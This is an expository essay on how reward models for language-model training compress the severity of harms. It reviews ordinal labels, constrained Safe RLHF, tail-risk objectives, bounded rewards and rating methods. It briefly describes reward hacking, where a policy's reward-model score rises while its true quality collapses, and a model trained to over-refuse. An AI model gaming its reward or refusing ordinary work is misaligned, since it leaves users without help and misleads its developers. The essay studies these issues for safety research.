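The phrase "slightly better" has no obvious numerical meaning. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose giving it one. They would tell raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. A tie would mean 50%, and "better" would mean 100%. If z is this share and g is the first answer's reward minus the second's, the loss is

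z × ln(1 + e^(−g)) + (1 − z) × ln(1 + e^g)

which is lowest at the gap that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to a preference rate of z. That is 1.1 for a label of 75%, while a label of 100% has no finite best gap.

Liu and colleagues assume that raters' labels are correct on average. If 80% of people really prefer an answer, 60% of raters might call it "better" and 40% might call it a tie. Counting each tie as half a preference gives 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. They compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The guesses varied widely, but their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the ox's actual weight. They prove that, under this assumption, graded labels never make a reward model more prone to fitting random noise than binary labels do, and often make it less so.

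They tested the idea with two small language models, training each one on labels of different fineness and then measuring its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama model | Gemma model |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Liu and colleagues generated these labels from the scores of an existing reward model, not from human raters, so the assumption that labels are correct on average was true by design. The results show that finer labels help if raters can estimate agreement, but the study didn't test whether they can.

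Even perfect estimates of agreement would not measure severity. A rater who follows the instruction should give the strongest label both to the pair with a spelling error and to the pair with lethal advice, since nearly everyone agrees about both. In the earlier example of a recipe with or without an allergy warning, the votes split evenly, so the rater should call it a tie, although the warning matters a great deal to people with allergies. Without the instruction, the same rater might have called the version with the warning "much better" because of the risk to those people. Defining the labels as shares of people makes them more precise, but raters can then no longer use them to express severity.

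*Beyond Binary Preferences* describes a version of this method that Apple researchers used, with a share of 95% for the strongest label. That share sets a target reward gap of only 2.9, whereas a share of 100% would set no finite target. Developers therefore fix the limit for the strongest label in advance.

Agreement among raters and their stated strength of preference can be collected separately. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on each, and on raters' response times. Using raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved accuracy on RewardBench by 0.6 percentage points over plain Bradley-Terry, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.414). One likely reason for the small gain is that people's reports of preference strength are noisy.

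### Learning the thresholds

Fixed margins and fixed shares both require a developer to decide how far apart the labels are. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, to estimate these distances from the data. This approach resembles the threshold model of ratings, but its thresholds divide the reward gap between two answers rather than the perceived severity of one answer.

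Let g be the reward gap in favour of an answer, and let t₁ < t₂ < t₃ be the thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". The probability that a rater gives label k or a stronger one is

1 / (1 + e^(−(g − tₖ)))

The probability of exactly "better" is then the probability of at least "better" minus the probability of "much better". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label the rater gave. Training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together, so the steps between labels don't have to be equal.

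Suppose training produces thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 4, which are invented for this example.

| Label | Range of reward gaps | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Better | 1.5 to 4 | 2.75 |
| Much better | Above 4 | None, because the loss keeps falling |

Adding degrees of preference fixes the problem of infinite gaps for trivial preferences. If everyone calls the correct spelling "slightly better", the ordinal regression loss is lowest at a gap of 1 and rises as the gap widens.

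The top label has no such limit. Its loss is

ln(1 + e^(−(g − t₃)))

which is Meta's margin loss with t₃ as the margin. If B is "much better" than both C and D, both pairs have a learned margin of 4 instead of a fixed margin of 3, but the push is still the same for both. Ordinal regression can learn that the step into the last category is large, but not how far into that category a pair lies.

The method infers the distances between thresholds from how predictably raters use the labels, much as Rasch analysis inferred distances between marks on a pain scale. Two thresholds therefore end up far apart when raters rarely confuse the labels on either side, even if the harms don't differ greatly.

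The data don't fix the overall size of the rewards either. *Beyond Binary Preferences* proves that if a model fits every training label, multiplying all its rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss. To keep the rewards and thresholds from growing without limit, the researchers added a penalty on the squares of the thresholds. Squaring penalizes the largest threshold most, so it tends to compress the strongest preferences most.

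### Results on safety tests

The researchers trained three language models on two Nvidia datasets with seven levels of preference, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The next table compares fixed margins with the most successful version of ordinal regression, which uses the same thresholds in both directions. It shows accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench and a second benchmark, RM-Bench.

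| Dataset and model | RewardBench, fixed | RewardBench, learned | RM-Bench, fixed | RM-Bench, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 88.5% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 90.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 73.8% | 70.8% | 76.0% | 85.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 85.7% | 76.1% | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 78.0% | 80.8% | 76.5% | 88.1% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 70.0% | 69.5% | 71.8% | 72.5% |
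| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 64.3% | 75.3% | 67.8% | 72.7% |

The evidence that learned thresholds improve safety judgments is mixed. They did better in five of six cases on RM-Bench but only three of six on RewardBench, where the differences ranged from a gain of 11 points to a loss of almost 10. The researchers used a single random seed throughout, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

There is better evidence that the model learns how strongly raters prefer an answer. On 448 new pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. For models trained with the older losses and fitted with thresholds afterwards, the best results were 16% and 49%.

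The model with learned thresholds made 282 mistakes on RewardBench, with an average size of 0.5 points, compared with 433 mistakes averaging 3.8 points for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Part of the drop in size may only reflect a change of units, because the penalty on the thresholds also keeps rewards within a narrow range. A fairer comparison would divide the average size of each model's mistakes by its typical reward gap.

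Another experiment suggests that these benchmarks hardly measure preference strength. The researchers moved every training label one level up or down at random, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference. Training on the altered labels gave an average accuracy of 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. The researchers reasonably present this as evidence that the method tolerates careless labelling, but it also means that a model can do equally well on the benchmark after much of the information about strength has been scrambled.

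### What graded comparisons can recover

Graded comparisons mainly keep trivial preferences from looking as strong as serious ones. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, binary comparisons favour a model with two small improvements, worth 0.2 each, over one with a medical fix worth 100. If raters call the medical fix "much better" and each small improvement "slightly better", and these labels correspond to reward gaps of 3 and 1, the model with the medical fix wins by 3 to 2.

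But if the other model makes four small improvements, it wins by 4 to 3, even though those improvements are worth only 0.8 in total. The result would be the same if the medical error could kill thousands of people, because raters have no label stronger than "much better". A developer could raise the gap for "much better" from 3 to 500 so that the medical fix always outweighs a few small improvements. Every other "much better" pair would then get a gap of 500 too, including one that compares a well-written poem with a dull one.

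## When a compressed reward changes what a model does

Within a single prompt, a reward gap of 500 would have almost the same effect as a gap of 4, because the ideal policy makes an answer exponentially less likely as its reward falls below another's. If one answer is safe and another is lethal, a moderate gap is enough to make the lethal one very rare. Compression matters when a change to the model makes one answer much worse and many others slightly better.

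### Why a moderate gap is enough within one prompt

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, includes a short derivation of the policy that maximises the training objective, expected reward minus β times the KL penalty. For one prompt x, the benefit of giving an answer y slightly more probability is

r(x, y) − β(ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + 1)

At the best policy this benefit is the same for every answer, because otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would raise the total. Rearranging gives

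π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its probability under the starting model, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled. If a safe answer's reward is higher than a harmful one's by g, the odds of the harmful answer relative to the safe one fall by a factor of exp(g/β).

| Reward gap | Fall in relative odds, β = 0.1 | Fall in relative odds, β = 1 |
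|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 400 times | 1.8 times |
| 1.1 | 60,000 times | 3 times |
| 4 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ times | 55 times |

Suppose the starting model gives a safe answer and lethal dosage advice equally often. With β at 0.1 and a reward gap of 4, the odds of the lethal answer fall by a factor of e⁴⁰, to about one in 2.4 × 10¹⁷. Widening the gap to 10,000 would make no noticeable difference. A tie between C (dosage advice that could kill one person) and D (a contribution to mass deaths) also does no harm here, since the model would almost never give either answer.

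The smallest gap in the table comes from the earlier example, where 70% of raters overlooked the error in the dosage advice. With β at 0.1, the model would still give the lethal answer about once in 400 replies. But this gap is small because raters missed the danger, not because the scale compressed it.

A developer can also easily undo shrinking every reward by the same factor by lowering β, because dividing all rewards by ten has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying β by ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the starting model could give, and then only the order of the rewards matters. Some developers periodically replace the starting model in the penalty with the latest version of the policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*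 (2026) shows that, in theory, k rounds of this lead to the same policy as dividing β by k. In its experiments, the two methods reached similar scores from the reward model, but the resets scored higher on the true reward.

### Trade-offs across prompts

The formula sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, as if the model could improve one answer without changing any other, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also points out that practical algorithms only approximate the objective behind the formula. Whitfill and Slocum therefore describe training as choosing only from models that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the starting point.

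A small model, for example, may not distinguish a routine question about painkillers from one in which the user mentions liver disease in passing. It then has to answer both directly or both cautiously. Direct answers satisfy nearly every user but are occasionally lethal to one with liver disease.

Suppose one point is the severity of a curt answer. A change to the model improves 100,000 ordinary answers by 0.05 points each, for a total of 5,000 points, but also causes one answer like C. Whether training should accept the change depends on how severe C is.

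| Cost of the harmful answer | Net effect of the change | Improvements needed to offset the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4,996 | 80 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 (C's assumed severity) | −5,000 | 200,000 |
| 10,000,000 (D's assumed severity) | −9,995,000 | 200 million |

The break-even severity is 5,000. If the scale allows a penalty of at most 4, the total favours the change, even if the harmful answer were like D. With a four-point limit, 81 barely noticeable improvements outweigh any catastrophe. The answers are already in the correct order, so better ranking would not help.

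Even an accurate penalty would not always help. InstructGPT's final training step used 31,000 prompts. If C appears once in about 100,000 answers, and the policy answers each prompt once, there is a 73% chance that C never appears during training. A penalty of 10,000 would have no effect in most training runs and would produce one very large update in the rest.

### Uncertain consequences

Severity can also change which answer to a single prompt is best when the consequences of an answer are uncertain. Suppose that for almost every user, a detailed answer about a pathogen is worth 1 point more than a refusal, but one user in a million uses it to cause mass deaths, a harm of 10,000,000 points. The expected harm of answering is then 10 points, so the model should refuse. If the scale caps the harm of mass deaths at 4 points, the expected harm falls to 0.000004 points and the detailed answer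 looks better.

This problem arises when developers score outcomes and average them. Raters who consider the risk while reading the answer can instead mark it as worse than a refusal, and a moderate gap within that prompt is again enough to favor the refusal. But they would have to weigh a one-in-a-million chance correctly, with no scale for recording the calculation.

### Limits on average cost

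Many safety methods keep harm out of the main reward. In Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) summarises, one model scores helpfulness, R, and another scores harmfulness, C. Training maximises the average of R while keeping the average of C at or below a limit d. In practice it maximises

E[R − λ(C − d)]

and adjusts λ as it goes, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

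Any compression in the costs also affects this limit. In the example with 100,001 answers, a harmful answer with a cost of 4 raises the average cost by 0.00004, while one with a cost of 10,000 raises it by 0.1. A limit of 0.01 would therefore permit the change in the first case and block it in the second. A larger λ increases the weight of every harm by the same factor, so it cannot make lethal advice count for more relative to bad tax advice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, but the guarantee concerns average cost and does not correct costs that understate severe harms.

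Averages also let very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. They started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average-cost limit did not make it safer.

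Their alternative counts only costs above zero, so a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. They trained two small models and measured the share of safe answers, first with the cost model used in training and then with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Starting model and method | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, costs above zero only | 96.1% | 72.0% |
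| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, costs above zero only | 91.5% | 68.6% |

GPT-4's figures are the better evidence, because a policy can learn to score well on the cost model used to train it. They show a clear improvement over Safe RLHF, but GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of the answers unsafe. Neither measure shows how severe the unsafe answers were.

### Banning a category of answer

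Peng and colleagues' stated goal, that every answer have a cost of zero or less, is stricter than their algorithm. This rule excludes C whether it costs 4 or 10,000, because both are above zero. In the formula for the ideal policy, a ban is equivalent to a reward of minus infinity, which reduces an answer's probability to exactly zero.

A ban also suits someone who thinks that no number of slightly better answers can justify a death. That person would reject any break-even point, whether it was 5,000 or some other number.

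Raters and models only have to recognise whether an answer belongs to the banned category, which may be easier than judging how bad it is. In the Safe RLHF-V project, Ji and colleagues trained a cost model on 30,000 preference examples. It distinguished safe from unsafe answers with 89.7% accuracy, but identified the more harmful of two answers with only 80.4% accuracy. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the first depends partly on how many of the answers were safe.

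Training algorithms usually turn a ban on unsafe answers back into a finite penalty. Peng and colleagues' method multiplies the cost of an unsafe answer by λ, but then divides that answer's whole contribution by 1 + λ to keep training stable. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the cost's weight therefore never exceeds 1, and a cost of 4 can again be outweighed by enough small improvements on other prompts.

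Ji and colleagues also wrote their limit as a rule for every answer but trained on average cost. They capped λ because training could collapse without a cap. In training, λ rose quickly to its cap, stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, then fell to zero. Once λ is zero, the policy is not penalized for a harmful answer, as long as such answers are rare enough to keep the average below the limit. Adjusting λ still worked better than fixing it in advance, since a poorly chosen fixed value could produce gibberish.

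No developer can guarantee that a language model will never give a banned answer, so a realistic rule sets a maximum rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million test answers with no violations. Choosing maximum rates still involves comparing severity, because a developer who allows C once in a million answers and D once in a billion is implicitly treating D as a thousand times worse.

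### Weighting the worst outcomes

Other methods judge a policy mainly by its worst answers. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a chosen fraction α, it is the average reward among the worst α of the outcomes. With α at 1 it is the ordinary average, and with α at 0.05 it is the average of the worst 5%. An equivalent formula, which is easier to use in training, is

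CVaR = max over η of { η − E[max(η − Z, 0)] / α }

where Z is the reward and the best η is the threshold that marks off the worst outcomes.

Suppose model P gets a reward of 1 on 99% of its replies, but gives lethal advice on the other 1% and gets −4 for those. Model Q always gives a dull but safe reply and gets 0.5.

| | Average reward | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.95 | 0 |
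| Model Q | 0.5 | 0.5 |

P does better on the ordinary average, and Q does better on the average of the worst 5%, even though the lethal reply has a penalty of only 4. Averaging only the worst fraction α of replies can therefore make up for some compression, but it multiplies a penalty's weight by at most 1/α. With α at 0.05, a penalty of 4 can count for at most 80. If P gave lethal advice once in 1,000 replies instead of once in 100, its worst 5% would average 0.9 and P would do better on that measure too. Making a penalty of 4 count for 10,000 would require an α of 0.0004, and estimating that tail would take thousands of sampled replies.

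Liu and colleagues also apply the measure separately to each prompt's replies, then average the results across prompts. In the example with 100,000 small improvements, the harm falls on one prompt and the gains on others, so the change would still improve the average.

They trained a single policy that takes α as an input, so a developer can choose a cautious setting for medical advice and a looser one for creative writing. The policy performed about as well as separate models trained for each setting. Developers need this choice because small values of α can make a model too cautious to be useful.

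Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, pool the costs from all prompts. They sort the costs of the new policy and of the starting model from lowest to highest and compare them position by position. With Q(q) as the cost below which a share q of answers fall, training requires that

∫ w(q) × max(Q_start(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

The weights w(q) determine how much the worst costs matter, and κ is the required improvement. Pooling addresses the trade-off between prompts, but the tail has to be very thin. In the example, a cost of 4 blocks the change only if the developer looks at at most the worst 80 of the 100,001 answers.

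The requirement also has a gap because it adds up the positions where the new policy is safer and ignores those where it is more harmful. A large improvement in ordinary answers could therefore satisfy it even if the worst answers got worse. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if such reversals disappear, and report that the reversals typically shrink toward zero during training.

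They tested seven choices of weights on a small language model. The next table shows three of the seven. The last column gives results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers to each request was less harmful.

| Method | Safe answers, by the cost model | Wins / ties / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
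| Worst costs only (CVaR) | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

The two methods that emphasised the worst costs were somewhat safer than Safe RLHF, though the CVaR result on HarmBench is within the variation between training runs. As expected, the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail. Its answers also scored lower for helpfulness on the reward model. All the costs came from a model trained on pairwise comparisons, so if that model gives C and D the same cost, weighting the tail won't distinguish them.

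### Transforming the rewards

A developer can also stretch the bottom of the reward scale after training the reward model. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow the idea from economics, where an extra loaf of bread matters far more to a starving person than to a well-fed one. They apply one rule above a threshold τ and another below it. In the version they settled on, with τ at zero, a reward r becomes

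ln(r + 1) if r is above 0, and 2r otherwise

A reward of 4 shrinks to 1.6, while a reward of −4 becomes −8. Improving an already safe answer therefore adds little reward, and the penalty for harmful answers doubles.

Gemma 2B, a small Google model, was trained on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, with only the harmlessness reward transformed. An AI judge compared each version with a model trained on the untransformed sum. The win rates exclude ties.

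| Version | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both changes | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Logarithm only | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Doubling only | 65% | 52% | 60% |

More than half the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the 75% is less impressive than it sounds. It falls to 61% if each tie counts as half a win. With the logarithm alone, the model avoided answering questions, which explains its 7% for helpfulness. The best settings came from a search over a few values, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for larger models.

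Doubling is a very small correction for severity. In the cross-prompt example, it raises the penalty for C from 4 to 8, so it takes 160 small improvements to offset it instead of 80. A developer could choose a much steeper curve that turned a score of −3 into −10,000 and a score of −4 into −10,000,000. This would restore the assumed severities if C always scored −3 and D always scored −4, but the developer would have to know those severities already. If both answers score −4, no transformation of the score can separate them.

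### Which reward errors affect training

A compressed reward is one kind of wrong reward, and not every wrong reward harms training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which errors matter for policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for the final training step. These raise or lower the logit of each answer, a number that determines its probability. In the simplest version of their model, the logit of answer y changes at the rate

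π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where V is the policy's current average reward. An answer therefore loses ground whenever its reward is below average, and an answer that the policy almost never gives has almost no influence.

An error is therefore usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the initial average, unless the answer was actually the best one. Scoring D at −4 instead of −10,000,000 is such an error, since either score makes the policy less likely to produce D. This supports the earlier conclusion that compression hardly matters within one prompt.

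The second harmless kind of error concerns improbable answers. Shang and colleagues prove that if two reward functions disagree only about rare enough answers, they produce nearly the same policy. But their rewards run from −1 to 1, so a one-in-a-million difference between policies is negligible. That difference would matter if it consisted of answers like D. The proof also covers only one prompt, so it leaves out the trade-offs that make compression dangerous.

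Some errors in the reward even help a model learn. In one simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more common at the start, the policy settled on it and took a long time to find the best one. Scoring the mediocre answer at −1 removed the delay. This is a reason to be cautious about giving mild harms intermediate scores. If a model often responds to a dangerous request with mildly harmful advice and rarely refuses, a middling score for that advice could keep it from learning to refuse.

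Shang and colleagues used these results to design a better test of reward models, called harm-aware accuracy, where "harm" means harm to training, not to people. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a wrong ranking if every worse answer still scores below the policy's average for that prompt.

The researchers trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Harm-aware accuracy also would not penalize a reward model for ranking D above C, as long as both scored below average. That is sensible for predicting average quality, but a developer could not use the measure to detect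 when a reward model ranks the worst answers in the wrong order.

### The case for bounded rewards

Large rewards can ruin training. When a policy finds answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking, an unlimited score lets it keep gaining from the same trick. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that rewards should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method replaces the reward r with

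1 / (1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

where r_ref is the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. The result always lies between 0 and 1.

Compressing the reward helps partly by stabilizing the critic, a second network that some algorithms train to predict future reward. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which causes overly large changes to the policy. The benefit was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic.

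Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with several versions of the reward and had an AI judge compare each trained model with the model before this training. The win rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original, without limits | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of the bounded reward, with a stricter reference | 47.6% |
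| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Fu and colleagues' bounded reward | 70.8% |

The model trained on the original reward lost almost every comparison, although its scores from the reward model kept rising. Clipping did no better, perhaps because its limits moved with the running average. The logarithmic version is the most relevant to severity, because it limits how much a good answer can gain but not how much a bad one can lose. It avoided the collapse but did clearly worse than the fully bounded reward. This is some evidence against using a scale with no lower limit, but the experiment used general helpfulness data and did not measure severe harms.

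Fu and colleagues' formula almost erases the differences between low rewards. An answer 4 points below the reference gets 0.018, and an answer 10 points below gets 0.00005. They justify the levelling-off mainly as protection against exploitation at high rewards, which does not require compressing the low rewards given to harmful answers.

Mistaken labels are a better reason to limit harm ratings. Suppose a good answer to an ordinary medical question is worth 1 more than a refusal, but one label in 10,000 mistakenly lists the answer's severity as 10,000,000. The average harm assigned to answering is then 1,000, and a model trained on that average would refuse. With a limit of 4, the same mistakes add only 0.0004. Without the limit, such mistakes would have to be rarer than one in ten million for answering to score higher than refusing. Discarding extreme labels that no other rater shares would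 remove many of these mistakes, but it would occasionally remove a correct warning too.

None of these studies tested penalties nearly that large. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment, doubling the penalty for harm did not make answers more evasive, so moderate increases need not cause excessive refusal.

Developers can also give severe harms more weight without using large scores. If training includes dangerous prompts 2,500 times as often as users ask them, a penalty of 4 on those prompts has the same weight in the total as a penalty of 10,000. The policy also gets enough examples of the rare cases to learn from them. The extra weight applies to every response to these prompts, including good ones, so wrongly refusing a nurse's question about a dose would also count 2,500 times as much.

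## Ways of asking that could preserve severity

A developer who repeats dangerous prompts during training still has to decide how many times. Repeating them 2,500 times makes sense only if C (dosage advice that could kill one person) deserves 2,500 times the penalty of 4 that a short scale allows. Steeper penalties and limits on average cost depend on the same kind of number.

Several other ways of questioning raters might preserve severity. Raters' responses must at least separate C from D (a contribution to mass deaths), preferably by roughly the right factor. A method that does this may still be too noisy or too slow for thousands of answers. It also matters whether researchers have tried it on AI answers, because people who compare illnesses consistently may be worse at judging what a chatbot's advice will lead to.

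### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons alone can't always identify the best model, and they propose asking raters about money. A rater picks the better of two answers and states the most they would pay to get it rather than the other. In another version, raters treat one reference improvement as worth 1 and value the rest relative to it.

If w is the payment, training minimises

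(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

which is lowest when the reward gap equals the payment. Each pair therefore has its own finite target, even when everyone prefers the same answer. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with accurate payments for every pair of answers, this method always finds the available model that the developer likes best. They assume that a dollar is worth the same to a rater however many dollars the rater has already spent.

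Five hired labellers, a mix of students and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgments on answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They said naming a payment took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing an answer. Only one labeller judged each pair used for training. On a small shared set, their "congruence" was about 67%, which probably means they agreed on the better answer that often.

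The most convincing experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which model they preferred overall. Training on a rater's payments favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 trials, against 83.29% for training on the same rater's preferences. The entire difference comes from the 48 trials where the two methods chose different models. Training on payments led to an acceptable choice in 44 of these and training on preferences in 16, with ties counted as acceptable for both. This is direct evidence that payments help with trade-offs between prompts, but the experiment tests only whether each rater's payments match that rater's own choice of model.

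Whitfill and Slocum also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the full dataset, using direct preference optimisation for the preferences and an adapted version for the payments. Claude judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | Preferences | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
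| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As intended, training on payments somewhat reduced accuracy on style and increased it on substance. But most of these figures are close to what guessing would produce, and they have no margins of error. They also depend heavily on β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a small β, the payment-weighted score was 75.6% for training on payments and 47.2% for training on preferences. With a large β, the scores were 28.2% and 22.8%, which cut the lead for payments from 28.4 points to 5.4.

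In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the labels, training on payments gave better results after 2,000 steps than training on preferences did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that payments would be worth collecting even if they yielded a tenth as much data, although these figures support a ratio of only about one-seventh. The simulated payments had no noise.

None of this tests extreme harms. Whitfill and Slocum take the payments' single peak and thin tails as a sign that pooling them across raters causes no great problems. If the data had included answers like C and D, and raters had valued them in proportion, one tail would have been extremely long. The published example of a high payment is 6.34, for replacing an answer that consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". That is about 49 times the published example of a low payment, for a more formal and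 informative account of the nuclear family.

Whitfill and Slocum make raters comparable by dividing each rater's payments by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the payments spread. This would also hide how severe a catastrophe is. Suppose someone judges 1,000 pairs, one of which involves a harm far worse than all the others. After the division, that pair has a value of about 32, however bad the harm was. If one rater's worst case was C and another's was D, both cases would get a value of about 32. Dividing each rater's payments by their payment for a shared reference case would avoid this.

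Squared error is also a problem when payments span a huge range. A 1% error on a gap of 10,000,000 adds 10 billion to the loss, a hundred times as much as ignoring a gap of 10,000. The reward model would therefore fit D's exact value closely and nearly everything else poorly. A developer could fit the logarithms of the payments instead, but would have to convert the predictions back before averaging them, or the average would again underweight rare catastrophes.

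Asking people what they would pay also has limits. Someone who earns $15 an hour cannot pay $10 million to prevent a massacre, so the payment would have to be hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly, but that research can't have covered sums this large. The amounts people state can also fail to rise with the size of the harm, as with the people who would pay no more to save 200,000 birds than 2,000.

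### Numbers relative to a reference answer

Magnitude estimation doesn't require raters to imagine spending money. In *RankME* (2018), crowd workers used it to score machine-written sentences relative to a reference sentence, with a shared modulus. Some judged each system's output separately, while others judged the outputs of three systems side by side. The table shows how well workers agreed when they judged each quality in a separate task, where 1 is perfect agreement.

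| Quality judged | 6-point scale | Reference, one at a time | Reference, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Unbounded numbers were therefore less noisy than a short scale here, unlike in the punitive damages study, where jurors had no modulus. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes how the organisers of a text-generation contest later used the side-by-side method to rank 20 systems and a baseline.

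Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, tried a similar method on chatbot replies to 50 Reddit conversations, with 40 workers for each format. When workers rated replies against a human reply set at 100 (the modulus), agreement on coherence was 0.92, compared with 0.77 on a 6-point scale, but the task took 43 minutes on average instead of 33.

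Part of that agreement may come from the anchor rather than from finer judgment. Workers' ratings of readability and coherence correlated at only 0.1 on the 6-point scale, but at 0.79 with the modulus. Santhanam and Shaikh suggest that workers may have stayed close to 100 on both questions. The study also limited scores to between 0 and 999. On a harm scale with the same limits and C set at 100, D could score at most 999, although it should score 100,000 given its assumed severity.

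Linguists have found less benefit. Weskott and Fanselow, in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, compared magnitude estimation with 7-point ratings and yes-or-no judgments of German sentences. In three experiments the formats were about equally informative, but magnitude estimates were more likely to contain uninformative variation. They also cite evidence that changing the modulus can alter the pattern of answers instead of multiplying them all by the same factor. These results are a good reason not to expect open-ended numbers to provide more information on ordinary material. But one bad sentence can hardly be a thousand times less acceptable than another, so the experiments don't show what happens when cases differ as much as C and D.

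A single modulus would be a poor guide across that range. Developers could instead print several references on the form, with B (wrong tax advice) at 10 and C at 10,000, and ask raters to use the nearest one. Even then, ratios judged in separate steps may not multiply correctly. Weskott and Fanselow describe an experiment in which people made a tone twice as loud, then made the result three times as loud. The final tone should have been six times as loud as the original, but it was quieter than the one they produced when aiming for five times the original loudness in one step. Raters should therefore judge some harms against two different references so that developers can check whether the answers are consistent.

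A finer bounded scale would be simpler than magnitude estimation, which requires researchers to adjust for each person's choice of numbers. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) tests a 100-level scale for judging search results as a compromise between magnitude estimation and a scale with a few categories. A 100-level scale for harm would still have a fixed maximum, so extreme harms that differ in severity could receive the same score.

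### Choosing the best and worst

In best-worst scaling, raters see several items, usually four, and choose the highest and the lowest instead of assigning numbers. If A is the least harmful of four answers and D the most harmful, only the order of B and C is unknown, so two choices determine five of the six possible comparisons. An item's score is the share of times raters chose it as highest minus the share of times they chose it as lowest, which ranges from −1 to 1.

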